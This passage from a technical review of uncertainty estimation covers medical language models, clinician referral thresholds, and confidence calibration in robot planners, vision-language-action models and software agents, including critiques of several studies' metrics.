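| High potassium | 0.481 | 0.481 | 0.025 | 0.177 |
| Low blood sugar | 0.273 | 0.240 | 0.136 | 0.799 |
| Low sodium | 0.316 | 0.275 | 0.175 | 0.906 |
| Anaemia | 0.321 | 0.275 | 0.199 | 0.967 |
| High blood pressure | 0.115 | 0.118 | 0.091 | 0.546 |
| High blood lipids | 0.116 | 0.105 | 0.083 | 0.511 |
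| Heart attack | 0.032 | 0.034 | 0.030 | 0.168 |

The ensemble had the lowest ECE on every task, but its two largest gains, for low platelets and high potassium, are misleading. On both tasks, the single decoder had an NLL of 0.69, which suggests that it gave almost every patient a probability near 50% and had learned almost nothing. A single decoder trained on all five laboratory outcomes together had an ECE of only 0.020 for low platelets, so reducing the calibration error on that task didn't require an ensemble.

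On the other eight tasks, the average ECE was 0.185 for the single decoder, 0.165 with dropout and 0.115 with the ensemble. The ensemble's improvement is worthwhile, but its NLL was still worse than 0.693 on four of these tasks. The five decoders also shared the same transformer, so disagreement among them could not reveal gaps in what the transformer had learned. The same objection applies to adapter methods with a frozen base model.

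Chen and colleagues also tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 100 records for each group of outcomes, after turning the medical codes into sentences. Each model predicted each outcome five times, and the entropy of its answers was the uncertainty score. The score's AUROC for detecting wrong predictions averaged 0.49 over the ten outcomes for each model, no better than chance. Pooling the two models' answers raised the average to 0.65.

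An uncertainty score can be useful even when the predictions are not. For high potassium, the pooled answers had an AUROC of 0.85 for detecting wrong predictions, but the predictions had an AUROC of only 0.26, so the models tended to rank patients with high potassium below those without it.

### MedBayes-Lite

In *MedBayes-Lite*, Hossain, Nipu and colleagues (2025) propose a three-step method for adding Bayesian uncertainty to clinical language models without retraining them.

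1. Monte Carlo dropout runs the model several times and measures how much the internal representation of each token varies.
2. The attention layers, which combine information from different tokens, give less weight to those that vary most. If token $j$ has an attention weight $\alpha_j$ and an uncertainty $U_j$, its new weight is proportional to $\alpha_j e^{-\lambda U_j}$. With $\lambda = 1$, two tokens with equal weights and uncertainties of 0 and 1 would end up with 73% and 27%.
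3. The system abstains when a confidence score based on entropy is too low. For $K$ possible answers with probabilities $p$, the score is

$$C(p) = 1 - \frac{H(p)}{\log K}$$

This score isn't the probability of being right. When there are two possible answers, a probability of 90% gives a score of only 0.53, and a score of 0.8 requires a probability of about 97%. If a hospital set the threshold at 0.8 expecting 80% accuracy, the model would abstain far more often than the hospital intended.

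Hossain and colleagues tested MedBayes-Lite on exam questions, questions about research abstracts, and MIMIC-III, a collection of intensive-care records that includes clinical notes. For the patient records, they report only two measures, both of which they devised. The clinical uncertainty score is a version of ECE that gives more weight to dangerous errors, and lower is better. The trustworthiness index combines coverage with accuracy among the answered cases, and higher is better. With GPT-4 on MIMIC-III, MedBayes-Lite lowered the clinical uncertainty score from 0.67 to 0.23 and raised the trustworthiness index from 0.45 to 0.80.

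These figures are hard to interpret. When the researchers added dropout to a smaller model, ClinicalBERT, both measures got worse, and they described this as intentional caution. If a change in either direction counts as success, the measures can't show whether the method works. The results for patient records also lack ECE, NLL and AUROC, which would allow comparison with other methods.

The ordinary measures support more modest claims. After a switch from questions about abstracts to exam questions, MedBayes-Lite lowered GPT-2's ECE from 0.182 to 0.113. However, isotonic regression had the lowest ECE in a comparison on exam questions. This simple correction fits a rising curve to held-out examples, much as temperature scaling fits a single number.

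The paper gives other reasons for doubt. Hossain and colleagues claim in the abstract that flagging uncertain predictions could prevent up to 41% of diagnostic errors, but they describe no experiment that measures this. Dropout requires access to a network's internals, which OpenAI doesn't give users of GPT-4, and they don't explain how they applied it. One of the results they count as a success is lower confidence in a true statement, that warfarin reduces clotting. They also say that ten samples add less than 10% to the running time, but they measured an increase from 32 to 60 milliseconds, or 88%.

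Neither MedBayes-Lite nor the health-record ensembles learn a distribution over LoRA matrices, so they aren't tests of methods such as BLoB, ScalaBL or Laplace-LoRA. In the comparison by Lin and colleagues, the health results for those methods come from MMLU exam questions. Patient records would be a harder test because the outcomes are often rare, the notes are incomplete, and patients and record-keeping at a new hospital may differ from those at the hospital where the model was tuned.

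## Referring uncertain medical answers to clinicians

To use selective prediction, a hospital chooses a confidence threshold and sends every case below it to a clinician. The benefit depends on how many errors fall below the threshold and on how many of those the clinician corrects.

Suppose a system answers 1,000 cases and gets 100 wrong. The hospital flags the 200 least confident answers, which contain 60 of the errors. The other 800 go out without review, and 40 of them are wrong. If clinicians correct 80% of the flagged errors, they fix 48 and miss 12, so 52 errors remain. Flagging 200 cases at random would have caught about 20 errors, of which clinicians would have fixed about 16, leaving 84.

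The clinicians also review 140 answers that were right. If they wrongly change 5% of these, they add seven errors and the total rises to 59.

### Choosing the threshold

A higher threshold catches more errors, but each additional error takes more reviews to find. The table extends the example, again assuming that clinicians correct 80% of flagged errors and leave right answers unchanged.

| Cases flagged | Errors among them | Errors remaining | Extra reviews per extra error corrected |
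|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | – |
| 200 | 60 | 52 | 4.2 |
| 400 | 80 | 36 | 12.5 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 20 | 37.5 |

If a missed error does 20 times as much harm as a review costs, the hospital should flag 400 cases but not all 1,000. For a single case, let $c$ be the system's confidence, $L$ the harm of an error, $R$ the cost of a review and $h$ the share of flagged errors that clinicians correct. If the confidence is calibrated, review is worthwhile when

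$$(1-c)\,h\,L > R \;\iff\; c < 1 - \frac{R}{hL}$$

With $L = 20R$, the threshold falls from 95% for perfect reviewers to 93.75% for reviewers who correct 80% of errors, because each review prevents less harm.

The consequences of errors and referrals are hard to measure. *R-GCRED*, a framework for depression screening, penalizes a missed case twice as heavily as a false alarm. Its developers describe this ratio as an experimental setting, not an established measure of clinical harm. Errors also differ in how much harm they can do. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports that three language models whose answers to patients looked similar had substantially different risk profiles. Review takes clinicians' time and can have other drawbacks. The commentary *Ensuring trustworthy AI assisted guideline development for clinical practice* warns that a system that abstains too readily can delay care and withhold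 well-supported recommendations.

A cautious threshold can also make a system look more skilful than it is. In *Phase-Based Dynamic Prediction of Delayed Cerebral Ischemia After Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Hemorrhage*, a language model was less likely than intensive-care clinicians to give a low risk to patients who later developed delayed cerebral ischaemia, a complication of brain haemorrhage. The model was no better than the clinicians at distinguishing these patients from those who stayed well, but it rated fewer patients in both groups as low-risk.

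### Why the threshold has to be local

*Mind the Gap* (Testoni and Calixto, 2026) tested uncertainty scores for ten open language models across 11 clinical specialties and six question types. Calibration and discrimination varied by specialty and question type, so a referral threshold that suits cardiology may be wrong for paediatrics.

The same threshold can also create very different workloads. *Governing Clinical AI Deployment* (Yu, Collaco and colleagues, 2026) used ordinary statistical models, not language models, to predict outcomes in intensive care. With a confidence threshold of about 81%, a logistic regression model issued 85% of its predictions of death without review, and 5.7% of those were wrong. With almost the same threshold, it issued only 37% of its predictions of a stay longer than 72 hours without review, and 13.2% of those were wrong.

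Yu and colleagues also tested a way to choose a threshold that guarantees a limit on the error rate. A hospital takes local cases with known outcomes and tries 26 thresholds, from 50% to 100%. For each one, it uses a binomial test to check whether the error rate among the answered cases is convincingly below the chosen limit. The hospital uses the lowest threshold that passes. Because it runs 26 tests, each must meet a stricter significance level, 0.05/26, to keep the overall chance of a false guarantee below 5%.

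Even if the system makes no errors above a threshold, the hospital needs 60 answered cases above it to certify an error rate below 10%, and 623 to certify one below 1%. The guarantee assumes that future patients resemble the local sample, and it doesn't ensure that many cases will pass the threshold. At an error limit of 10%, the method let through 86% to 97% of the predictions of death. For the main model of long stays, it let through only 15% on average, even at a limit of 20%.

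### Simulated referral

Most of the evidence on referral comes from simulations, in which researchers take a system's past answers, remove the least confident ones and assume what a reviewer would have done with them. Yu and colleagues did this with 1,000 predictions of a long stay, of which 222 were wrong. Their rule combined confidence with scores for explanation quality and agreement with guidelines, but its decisions were almost the same as referring every case below about 71% confidence. The rule referred 235 cases, which included 81 of the 222 wrong predictions.

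| Share of referred errors that reviewers correct | Errors left with the rule | Errors left with random referral |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 181.5 | 196.0 |
| 80% | 157.2 | 180.4 |
| 100% | 141.0 | 170.0 |

Even perfect reviewers would leave 141 errors, or 64% of the total, because those predictions were above the threshold and nobody would review them.

Accuracy can look strikingly high when the reviewer is assumed to be perfect. In *Conversational AI for Child Abuse Detection Through Multistage Counseling*, a system based on the small model Qwen2.5-3B reached 100% accuracy by referring 54% of cases to a counsellor assumed to be always right. The researchers also considered counsellors who were right 90% or 80% of the time. At 90%, overall accuracy could be no higher than about 95%, even if the system made no mistakes on the cases it kept.

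Referring most cases to clinicians doesn't make the rest safe. *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains* tested an image classifier on digestive-tract images whose resolution differed from that of its training images. When the classifier kept only the 25% of cases with the highest confidence, its accuracy rose from 68% to 85%, but it still missed 39% of the abnormal cases among them. Experts would have had to review the other 75%.

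*CLIN-LLM*, a system that diagnoses patients from their symptoms and vital signs, flagged about 18% of its test cases for expert review. A hospital would also need to know how many of the system's errors were among those cases to judge whether reviewing them was a good use of the experts' time.

Hallucination risk scoring sends doubtful answers to a second model. *Agentic Hallucination Risk Scoring for Medical LLMs via Uncertainty Quantification* (Kapadia and Masum, 2026) describes software that computes five uncertainty signals when a medical language model answers a question. The software uses some of the signals to decide whether to escalate the answer, and the others to guide a GPT model that supplies clinical knowledge for a revision. On three sets of biomedical questions, Kapadia and Masum report a "safety increase" of up to 38% at the most sensitive threshold and no deterioration at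 any setting. A safeguard called Revert Baseline prevents deterioration. If it uses the answer key to recognize a bad revision, a hospital could not reproduce this result with real patients. The second model may also make the same errors as the first, so the study doesn't show how well review by clinicians would work.

### Letting the model decide when to abstain

Instead of applying a threshold, a developer can tell the model to abstain when it lacks enough information, but models often fail to do so. *When Confidence Fails* (2026) replaced the right answer to medical questions with an option to abstain, but the models rarely chose it and stayed highly confident. *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026) compared a model's abstentions with human judgements on altered medical questions. People agreed with 71% of the model's abstentions, but it abstained on only 13% of the questions where they thought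 it should. These percentages are rough estimates because they could come from as few as five abstentions that people agreed with.

Abstaining also does not settle what should happen next. Sharma and colleagues point out that a patient whose symptoms fit several diagnoses needs more tests, while a case unlike any the model can handle should go to a clinician. In *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, Yang and Wu (2026) gave models a separate action for each situation. A model could ask for one more piece of evidence, defer to a clinician or make a diagnosis. Yang and Wu made 200 cases by revealing 25%, 50%, 75% or all of the evidence for each of 50 synthetic patients.

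In 137 of the 200 cases, Qwen 3.8 27B, Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT-5.6 Terra did not all choose the same action. Qwen asked for more evidence in half of the cases where it already had all the evidence. Yang and Wu also tested Qwen with only two actions, diagnosing and abstaining.

| Qwen's final action | Two actions | Three actions |
|---|---|---|
| Right diagnosis | 105 | 78 |
| Wrong diagnosis | 32 | 30 |
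| No diagnosis | 63 | 92 |

The extra action prevented 14 of the 32 wrong diagnoses, but Qwen made 12 new ones. It also lost 43 right diagnoses and gained only 16. Among the cases it diagnosed, accuracy fell from 77% to 72%. Asking questions didn't clearly help. Qwen made a diagnosis after 68% of its own questions, compared with 57% of randomly chosen ones, but those diagnoses were right about 65% of the time either way. No clinicians took part, so the study doesn't show what would have happened to the deferred patients.

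### How well do real clinicians correct errors?

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology physicians answered exam-style questions, first alone and then after seeing a language model's answer with its sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% over 736 decisions. They corrected 110 of their own errors but changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. When they had been right and the model was wrong, they kept their answer only 65% of the time.

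These figures make an 80% correction rate look optimistic. If physicians reviewing the 60 flagged errors in the worked example had the right answer 70.8% of the time and kept it in 65% of those cases, they would correct about 28, leaving 72 errors instead of 52. This calculation is only illustrative, because questions that a model gets wrong may also be harder for physicians, while a warning that the answer is doubtful might make them more sceptical.

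Other clinicians resist AI advice more. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, dermatologists who were right kept their answer against wrong advice 86% of the time. But when they were wrong and the advice was right, they switched to it only 10% of the time, so they gained little from the system. Among 20 radiology residents in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, the odds of following a wrong estimate were about 91% lower for advanced residents than for beginners. A hospital that sends its flagged cases to junior staff should therefore expect them to correct fewer of the model's errors than senior staff would.

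### How people respond to displayed uncertainty

Showing uncertainty should make people less willing to accept wrong answers without putting them off right ones. General disclaimers seem to have no effect on whether people accept either. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which warning people that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how they used its diagnostic advice.

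More specific warnings can help. In *Enhancing Critical Thinking with AI* (2025), people answered questions with help from a system that sometimes hallucinated. When the system's answers contained many hallucinations, people who saw warnings tailored to the content were right 81% of the time, compared with 56% of those who saw no warnings. With few hallucinations, the figures were 89% and 64%. With none, both groups scored 100%, so the warnings didn't visibly stop people from using correct answers. This is weak evidence, though, because the task may have been too easy to reveal lost trust.

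*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which highlighting the uncertain parts of an answer reduced overreliance but also led people to reject more correct answers. In the paper's own experiment with 5,151 people, labels showing confidence or sources had a small effect on how accurate an answer seemed, and the effect vanished once participants learned whether the answer was right. Participants were sceptical of medical answers whatever the label.

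There is less evidence on clinicians. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a scoping review, found only two studies of showing users how certain the system was. In one, showing certainty improved diagnosis overall, but clinicians did worse when the system signalled high certainty. In *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026), five medical experts saw uncertainty scores alongside a model's classifications of blood cells and still agreed with wrong classifications in 12 of 30 responses. The study had no comparison group that saw the classifications without scores, so it is unclear whether the scores helped.

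Asking physicians to consider whether they should trust a system may not be enough either. *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems* had ten physicians judge whether to trust the system's diagnoses. They were right in 41.5% of cases, compared with 46% for ten physicians who were not asked to do this, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

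### When no warning looks like approval

Flagging some answers as uncertain can change how people read the others. One person Warren and colleagues interviewed took high confidence to mean that the system had already verified its answer, so she wouldn't need to check it. Nine physicians in *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis* trusted a model's outlines on spinal scans more when they also saw its uncertainty, and reviewed each scan in 39 seconds instead of 45. This saves time, but it improves safety only if the outlines they checked less carefully were correct.

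Cues other than the model's confidence can also lead clinicians to give up a right answer. In the study by Chanda and colleagues, physicians kept their own right answer in only 8 of 23 cases when they thought a source supported the model's wrong answer, compared with 23 of 25 when they saw no support. The researchers didn't assign the sources at random, so the cases may have differed in other ways.

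In the worked example, referral could lose its whole benefit if clinicians trusted the unflagged answers too much. Suppose clinicians used to read all 1,000 answers and caught half of the 100 errors, leaving 50. With flags, they correct 48 of the 60 flagged errors. If they keep reading the unflagged answers as carefully as before, they also catch 20 of the 40 errors there, and 32 errors remain in total. If they stop reading the unflagged answers, 52 remain, slightly more than without flags.

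A hospital can check for unflagged errors by having clinicians review a random sample of the answers that carried no warning. If 40 of 800 such answers are wrong, a sample of 50 would still contain no errors about 7% of the time, so the sample has to be large enough to make that unlikely. Clinicians would also learn more from seeing the measured error rate, here one in 20, than from the absence of a warning.

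## Uncertainty in robots, vehicles and software agents

Clinicians can check a model's answer before acting on it, but people may not have time to check an output that is itself an action, such as closing a robot's gripper or deleting a file. The action also changes the situation in which the model makes its next decision. The important estimate is therefore the probability that the whole task will succeed, which can be much lower than the confidence in any single step.

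If a task has ten steps that must all succeed, and each step independently succeeds 95% of the time, the task succeeds only about 60% of the time. Finishing 95% of tasks would require each step to succeed 99.5% of the time. Real errors are rarely independent. With the same 95% success rate per step, 95% of tasks succeed if the errors all fall in the same 5% of tasks, but only 50% succeed if no task contains more than one error. Even perfectly calibrated confidence in every step is therefore not enough to determine the task's chance of success. Errors can also cause more errors, because a robot that knocks over a cup then faces a scene unlike those in its training data.

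### A planner that asks for help

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced KnowNo, an early attempt to use conformal prediction to decide when a robot should ask a person for help. KnowNo chooses each action in four steps.

1. A language model reads the instruction and a text description of the scene, and writes four possible next actions, labelled A to D. The software adds option E, "an option not listed here".
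2. The model answers a multiple-choice question about which action is right, and the software records the probability of each letter. This avoids comparing whole sentences, whose probabilities fall with length.
3. Conformal prediction keeps every option above a threshold fitted on labelled scenarios.
4. If one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks a person to choose.

For example, if the instruction is "place the bowl in the microwave" and both a plastic bowl and a metal one pass the threshold, the robot asks which to use.

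An ordinary conformal guarantee averages over possible calibration sets, but a robot is calibrated on only one. Ren and colleagues therefore calibrated to a higher target to be 99% sure of reaching their desired success rate. With their 400 calibration scenarios, a success rate of 85% requires a target of about 89%.

Tasks with several steps need another change, because each action affects what the robot sees next and the steps are not exchangeable. The researchers treated each whole task as one calibration case and scored it by its worst step:

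$$s = 1 - \min_t p(y_t \mid x_t)$$

Here $y_t$ is the right action at step $t$. If the model gave the right actions probabilities of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.7, the score is 0.6. The robot uses the resulting threshold at every step. If the set at the worst step contains the right action, so do the sets at every other step. The guarantee therefore covers the whole task and does not require errors at different steps to be independent.

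The table gives results from two experiments with real robots. In one, a robot arm sorted toy food according to a person's preferences, with a target of 75%. In the other, a mobile robot handled objects in an office kitchen, with a target of 85%. The simple threshold adds options in order of probability until their total probability passes a set level. The researchers chose this level to match KnowNo's planning success.

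| Task and method | Right plan | Task completed | Tasks with a request for help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting: KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 92% |
| Sorting: simple threshold | 76% | 72% | 100% |
| Sorting: no help | 41% | 38% | 0 |
| Kitchen: KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% |
| Kitchen: simple threshold | 87% | 75% | 81% |
| Kitchen: no help | 62% | 51% | 0 |

KnowNo's advantage over the simple threshold was that it asked fewer questions, but it still asked for help in 46 of the 50 sorting tasks.

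The guarantee holds for any model, but a worse model requires help more often. Ren and colleagues replaced PaLM-2L with GPT-3.5, which was biased towards the letters D and E regardless of the options. Planning success in the kitchen scenarios stayed at 87%, but the share of cases with a request for help rose from 67% to 86%.

### Where the guarantee stops

In the kitchen experiment, KnowNo planned correctly 87% of the time, meeting its 85% target, but the robot completed only 76% of the tasks. The guarantee covers the choice of plan and assumes that the text describes every relevant object and that the robot can carry out the chosen action, so it doesn't cover failures such as the camera missing the metal bowl or the gripper dropping it.

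The guarantee also assumes that people answer correctly. If the robot asks for help in 67% of cases and people choose wrongly in a tenth of those, success could fall by up to 6.7 percentage points. New tasks must also come from the same source as the calibration tasks. Ren and colleagues imagine a robot collecting examples in its user's home, but labelling 400 multi-step tasks took them about four hours. Those labels could become outdated if the robot moved to another home.

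Later planners change the score used to build the conformal set. *LBAP* (2024) combines the language model's confidence with an estimate of whether an action is feasible. In a simple version of this idea, a model assigns 0.6 to "bring the Coke" and 0.4 to "bring the Sprite", but the estimate from camera images is a 5% chance that the Coke is there and a 95% chance that the Sprite is. Multiplying the two numbers for each drink and rescaling gives the Sprite 93%, so the robot may not need to ask. This method uses Bayesian reasoning about the scene and doesn't change the model's weights.

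*CoFineLLM* (2025) applies conformal prediction to the planner's fine-tuning. It keeps the worst-step score and relies on the proof by Ren and colleagues. Fine-tuning can make the prediction sets smaller, so the robot asks fewer questions, but it can't strengthen the guarantee.

### Confidence in robot movements

KnowNo chooses between plans written in words and leaves the movements to separate software. A vision-language-action model (VLA) turns camera images and an instruction directly into movements. Such a model can't reliably answer questions about its own confidence, and a robot can't try a physical task ten times to see whether its attempts agree. *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Zollo and Zemel, 2025) therefore tests whether the probabilities of the movement tokens can predict success.

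OpenVLA, one of the models they tested, writes one token for each of seven dimensions of movement, including the opening of the gripper. The confidence at time $t$ is the average probability of the chosen tokens:

$$c_t = \frac{1}{D}\sum_{d=1}^{D}\max_k p_{t,k}^{(d)}$$

If six of the seven tokens have a probability of 0.9 and the other has 0.3, the confidence is 0.81. The model is trained to predict the next movement, not the outcome of the task, so there is no guarantee that 81% of such tasks will succeed.

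Zollo and Zemel tested four VLAs and two compressed versions of OpenVLA on LIBERO, a simulator of tasks such as putting soup in a basket. They ran 500 trials for each of 22 combinations of model and task set. The table shows six of these combinations, with confidence measured before the robot moved. The last column gives the Brier score for using the model's overall success rate on that task set as its confidence in every trial.

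| Model and task set | Success | ECE | Brier | Brier with constant confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, Object | 88.0% | 0.060 | 0.108 | 0.106 |
| OpenVLA, Goal | 75.8% | 0.151 | 0.207 | 0.183 |
| OpenVLA, 10 | 53.2% | 0.381 | 0.398 | 0.249 |
| MolmoAct, Object | 93.6% | 0.046 | 0.062 | 0.060 |
| NORA, Object | 96.0% | 0.210 | 0.090 | 0.038 |
| UniVLA, Spatial | 97.2% | 0.162 | 0.064 | 0.027 |

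OpenVLA did worst on the set called 10, which includes tasks such as putting two items in a basket. If all its calibration error there was overconfidence, its average confidence was about 91%, although it failed almost half the time. This confidence is averaged over the tokens of the first movement, so it cannot fall just because a task needs more movements. NORA and UniVLA failed so rarely that most of their calibration error must have been underconfidence.

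Constant confidence has a better Brier score in all 22 combinations. A developer would need trial runs to know the success rate, but these figures still cast doubt on how informative the token probabilities are about a particular trial before it starts. The probabilities may still rank trials usefully, but Zollo and Zemel's four measures don't include AUROC, which would show whether they do.

### How confidence changes during a task

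In the OpenVLA experiments, confidence became better calibrated once the robot had started a task. Both ECE and the Brier score improved sharply until about halfway through, when the gap in confidence between successful and failed trials was usually widest. After that, calibration stopped improving or got worse again.

The late decline shows that confidence in a movement differs from confidence in completing the task. A robot that has knocked over a bottle may have almost no uncertainty about its next arm movement, even though it can no longer complete the task.

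Averaging confidence over all steps so far improved the Brier score but usually worsened the ECE. The average separated failed trials from successful ones better but was still far too high for the failed ones.

Zollo and Zemel illustrate a possible stopping rule with a task in which a robot puts a wine bottle on a rack. The robot would stop if its confidence was among the lowest 10% for that point in the task and it was within a few inches of an object. In one trial, the rule would have stopped the robot before it knocked the bottle down. In another, confidence started low but recovered before the robot was near the bottle, so the rule would have let it continue and succeed. The rule would also have stopped a third trial that went on to succeed. These trials are only illustrations, and the researchers measured progress as a share of each trial's final length, which isn't known while a robot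 is still working.

### Rephrasing the instruction and correcting each dimension

A prompt ensemble averages a model's confidence over different wordings of the same instruction. GPT-4o-mini wrote 20 versions of each instruction, such as "lift the black bowl" for "pick up the black bowl". The VLA computed a confidence for each version, but the robot followed only the original.

For OpenVLA, this reduced the ECE from 0.088 to 0.053 on the Spatial set, from 0.060 to 0.036 on Object and from 0.151 to 0.116 on Goal. The ECE of the other three models, tested only on Spatial, changed by less than 0.01. OpenVLA's Brier score on Spatial improved only slightly, from 0.150 to 0.145, which is still worse than the 0.142 that constant confidence would score.

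Rewording the instructions sometimes changed the movement as well as the confidence. OpenVLA chose the same six motion tokens for only 10% to 43% of the reworded instructions, depending on the task set. The differences in movement were mostly small, but part of the averaged confidence comes from movements the robot never made.

Zollo and Zemel's other correction, action-wise Platt scaling, fits a separate curve to each dimension of movement. Opening or closing the gripper appears in nearly every demonstration, while turning the wrist may be rare, so one correction may not suit both. The corrected confidence is

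$$\tilde c_t = \frac{1}{D}\sum_{d=1}^{D}\sigma\bigl(\alpha_d \max_k p_{t,k}^{(d)} + \beta_d\bigr)$$

where $\sigma$ is the function $1/(1+e^{-x})$, and $\alpha_d$ and $\beta_d$ are fitted to the outcomes of labelled trials. The ECE of individual dimensions differed by a factor of up to two. Correcting them separately lowered the overall ECE by almost 20% in some cases, compared with a single correction. The method needed labelled trials, here 100 of the 500 in each set, and like the prompt ensemble it left the robot's movements unchanged.

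### Reading confidence from internal features

Many newer VLAs use flow matching, which produces continuous movements without token probabilities. *VLAConf* (Huang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates confidence from the model's hidden states and the robot's position, by checking whether the current situation resembles those in successful demonstrations.

It does this with a coin-flip network. Each moment in a demonstration gets a random list of +1s and −1s, and a small network learns to predict the list from the hidden state. If a situation occurs $n$ times, it comes with $n$ different random lists, and the best prediction is their average. With $d$ numbers in each list, the average has an expected size of

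$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{d}\lVert q\rVert^2\right] = \frac{1}{n}$$

The output is 1 for a situation seen once and 0.01 for one seen 100 times, so a large output signals an unusual situation. The formula doesn't cover situations that never occurred, so for those the method depends on how the network generalizes. The network also receives the step number, because an open gripper is normal before the robot grasps a cup but not after the robot has lifted it. Platt scaling on labelled successes and failures then turns the output into a probability.

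The table compares VLAConf with a prompt ensemble based on Zollo and Zemel's. The results are averages over three LIBERO sets. The ensemble can't run on π0.5, a flow-matching model.

| Model and method | Before moving: ECE | Before moving: Brier | Halfway: ECE | Halfway: Brier | Time per estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, prompt ensemble | 0.036 | 0.170 | 0.028 | 0.165 | 713 ms |
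| OpenVLA-OFT, VLAConf | 0.034 | 0.161 | 0.119 | 0.107 | 65 ms |
| π0.5, VLAConf | 0.037 | 0.082 | 0.052 | 0.067 | 165 ms |

Before the robot moved, VLAConf's Brier scores were close to what constant confidence would give, 0.163 for OpenVLA-OFT and 0.079 for π0.5. Halfway through, they were clearly better. At that point, VLAConf also ranked π0.5's failures well, with an AUROC of 0.88 against 0.73 for a logistic regression trained on the same kind of features.

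The halfway results have a weakness that Huang and colleagues partly acknowledge. They based the halfway point of a successful run on when it succeeded, which nobody knows during the run. A failed run probably lasts until the time limit, so its halfway point would come later. The score was the highest value so far, which tends to be higher over more steps. Part of the separation between successes and failures could therefore come from how the researchers chose the halfway points.

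### Altered scenes and a real robot

Huang and colleagues also tested VLAConf on two versions of LIBERO with changes to the objects, layout, lighting, camera or task. OpenVLA-OFT's success rate fell to about 50% on one and 34% on the other. Halfway through the tasks, VLAConf's Brier scores were 0.045 and 0.033, compared with 0.165 and 0.175 for the prompt ensemble. Before the robot moved, the two methods scored almost the same.

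The researchers refitted the Platt scaling for each altered set, using labelled runs from that set. A robot entering a new kitchen has no such labels, so these results don't show that VLAConf stays calibrated when conditions change unexpectedly.

Even with refitting, VLAConf could fail badly. With semantic changes to the tasks, π0.5 succeeded 96.6% of the time, but the NLL of VLAConf's halfway confidence was 0.94, worse than the 0.69 from always giving 50% confidence. Its ECE and Brier score were both 0.034, the same as π0.5's failure rate. This suggests VLAConf gave nearly 100% confidence to almost every run, including the failures.

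In another experiment, low confidence triggered a brief handover to a stronger control policy. π0.5 completed 88.7% of 300 simulated tasks without help and 94.7% when VLAConf selected 10% of the runs for a handover. Success fell to 92.0% when VLAConf selected 30% of the runs. When 9% were selected at random, success was 89.7%. The researchers chose the runs from complete recordings, so a robot making these decisions as it worked might do less well.

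They also tested VLAConf on a real robot arm in 151 runs of three tasks.

| Task | Successful runs | ECE | Brier | Brier with constant confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Putting a cup on a table | 48 of 50 | 0.101 | 0.053 | 0.038 |
| Putting a toy duck in a cooker | 43 of 53 | 0.053 | 0.155 | 0.153 |
| Folding a towel | 24 of 48 | 0.158 | 0.271 | 0.250 |

Huang and colleagues conclude that the signal remains informative on physical tasks. But predicting each task's success rate for every run would have given a better Brier score on all three tasks. The results show that confidence was lower on harder tasks, but without AUROC they don't show that it could identify the runs that would fail.

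### What would count as evidence for vehicles

Robot arms can usually stop and wait for a person, while a car in traffic often can't. Delays also matter more for a car. At 30 metres per second, it travels about 21 metres in the 713 milliseconds that the prompt ensemble took for one estimate, and about 2 metres in the 65 milliseconds that VLAConf took. The experiments by Ren, Zollo, Huang and their colleagues didn't involve driving, so they don't show whether a driving model's confidence is calibrated.

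Tests of driving models can use recorded data, simulators or real roads, and each kind supports a different conclusion. In a test on recorded data, the car follows the human driver's path whatever the model chooses. Suppose a model steers 10 centimetres too far to the left every second. In the recording, the car is always back in the middle of its lane for the next decision, but on a road it would be a metre off after ten seconds. Such a test can check confidence in single decisions, but not in a whole journey.

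A simulator lets a driving system's errors accumulate and can repeat a dangerous situation thousands of times. Its results depend on how closely the simulated cameras, weather and other drivers resemble real ones. Any differences create a distribution shift, so a temperature or threshold fitted in a simulator may be wrong on the road.

Road tests avoid that problem, but failures are so rare that checking high confidence takes a lot of driving. A developer needs about three million kilometres without a failure to show with 95% certainty that a car fails less than once in a million kilometres. Checking calibration takes even more driving because the developer must observe enough failures at each level of confidence.

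### Software agents

Software agents use a language model to search, write code or operate other programs over many steps. Suppose an agent issuing a refund has 80% confidence that it has found the right customer and, if it has, 99% confidence in each of nine further steps. The average confidence is 97%, but the chance of a correct refund is 0.8 × 0.99⁹, or 73%. If the agent has the wrong customer, its confidence in the later steps may be just as high, just as a robot can have high confidence in its next movement after it has spoiled the task.

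Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs*, object more broadly to measures designed for single answers. Researchers mostly judge these measures by how well they predict whether a response is correct, which suggests using them only to accept or reject it. An agent has other options, such as asking the user or looking something up, and needs to know which would reduce its uncertainty.

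They propose measuring the expected fall in entropy from a piece of extra context $C$:

$$H[P(Y \mid x)] - \mathbb{E}_{C}\bigl[H[P(Y \mid x, C)]\bigr]$$

A single uncertainty score doesn't show how much each possible action would reduce an agent's uncertainty. An agent that has to book a flight to "Portland" and gives Oregon and Maine equal probability has 1 bit of uncertainty. Asking the user which state they mean would remove all of it, checking a calendar that indicates the right city 90% of the time would remove 0.53 bits, and asking about seats would remove none.

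On this view, epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty the agent can reduce by acting. Uncertainty about an ambiguous request is epistemic if the agent can ask what the user meant, although the usual classification calls it aleatoric. The distinction already affects how some robots respond to requests. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues describe a 2024 system by Park and colleagues that first checks whether an uncertain request is feasible, then asks for clarification if it is and declines if it isn't.

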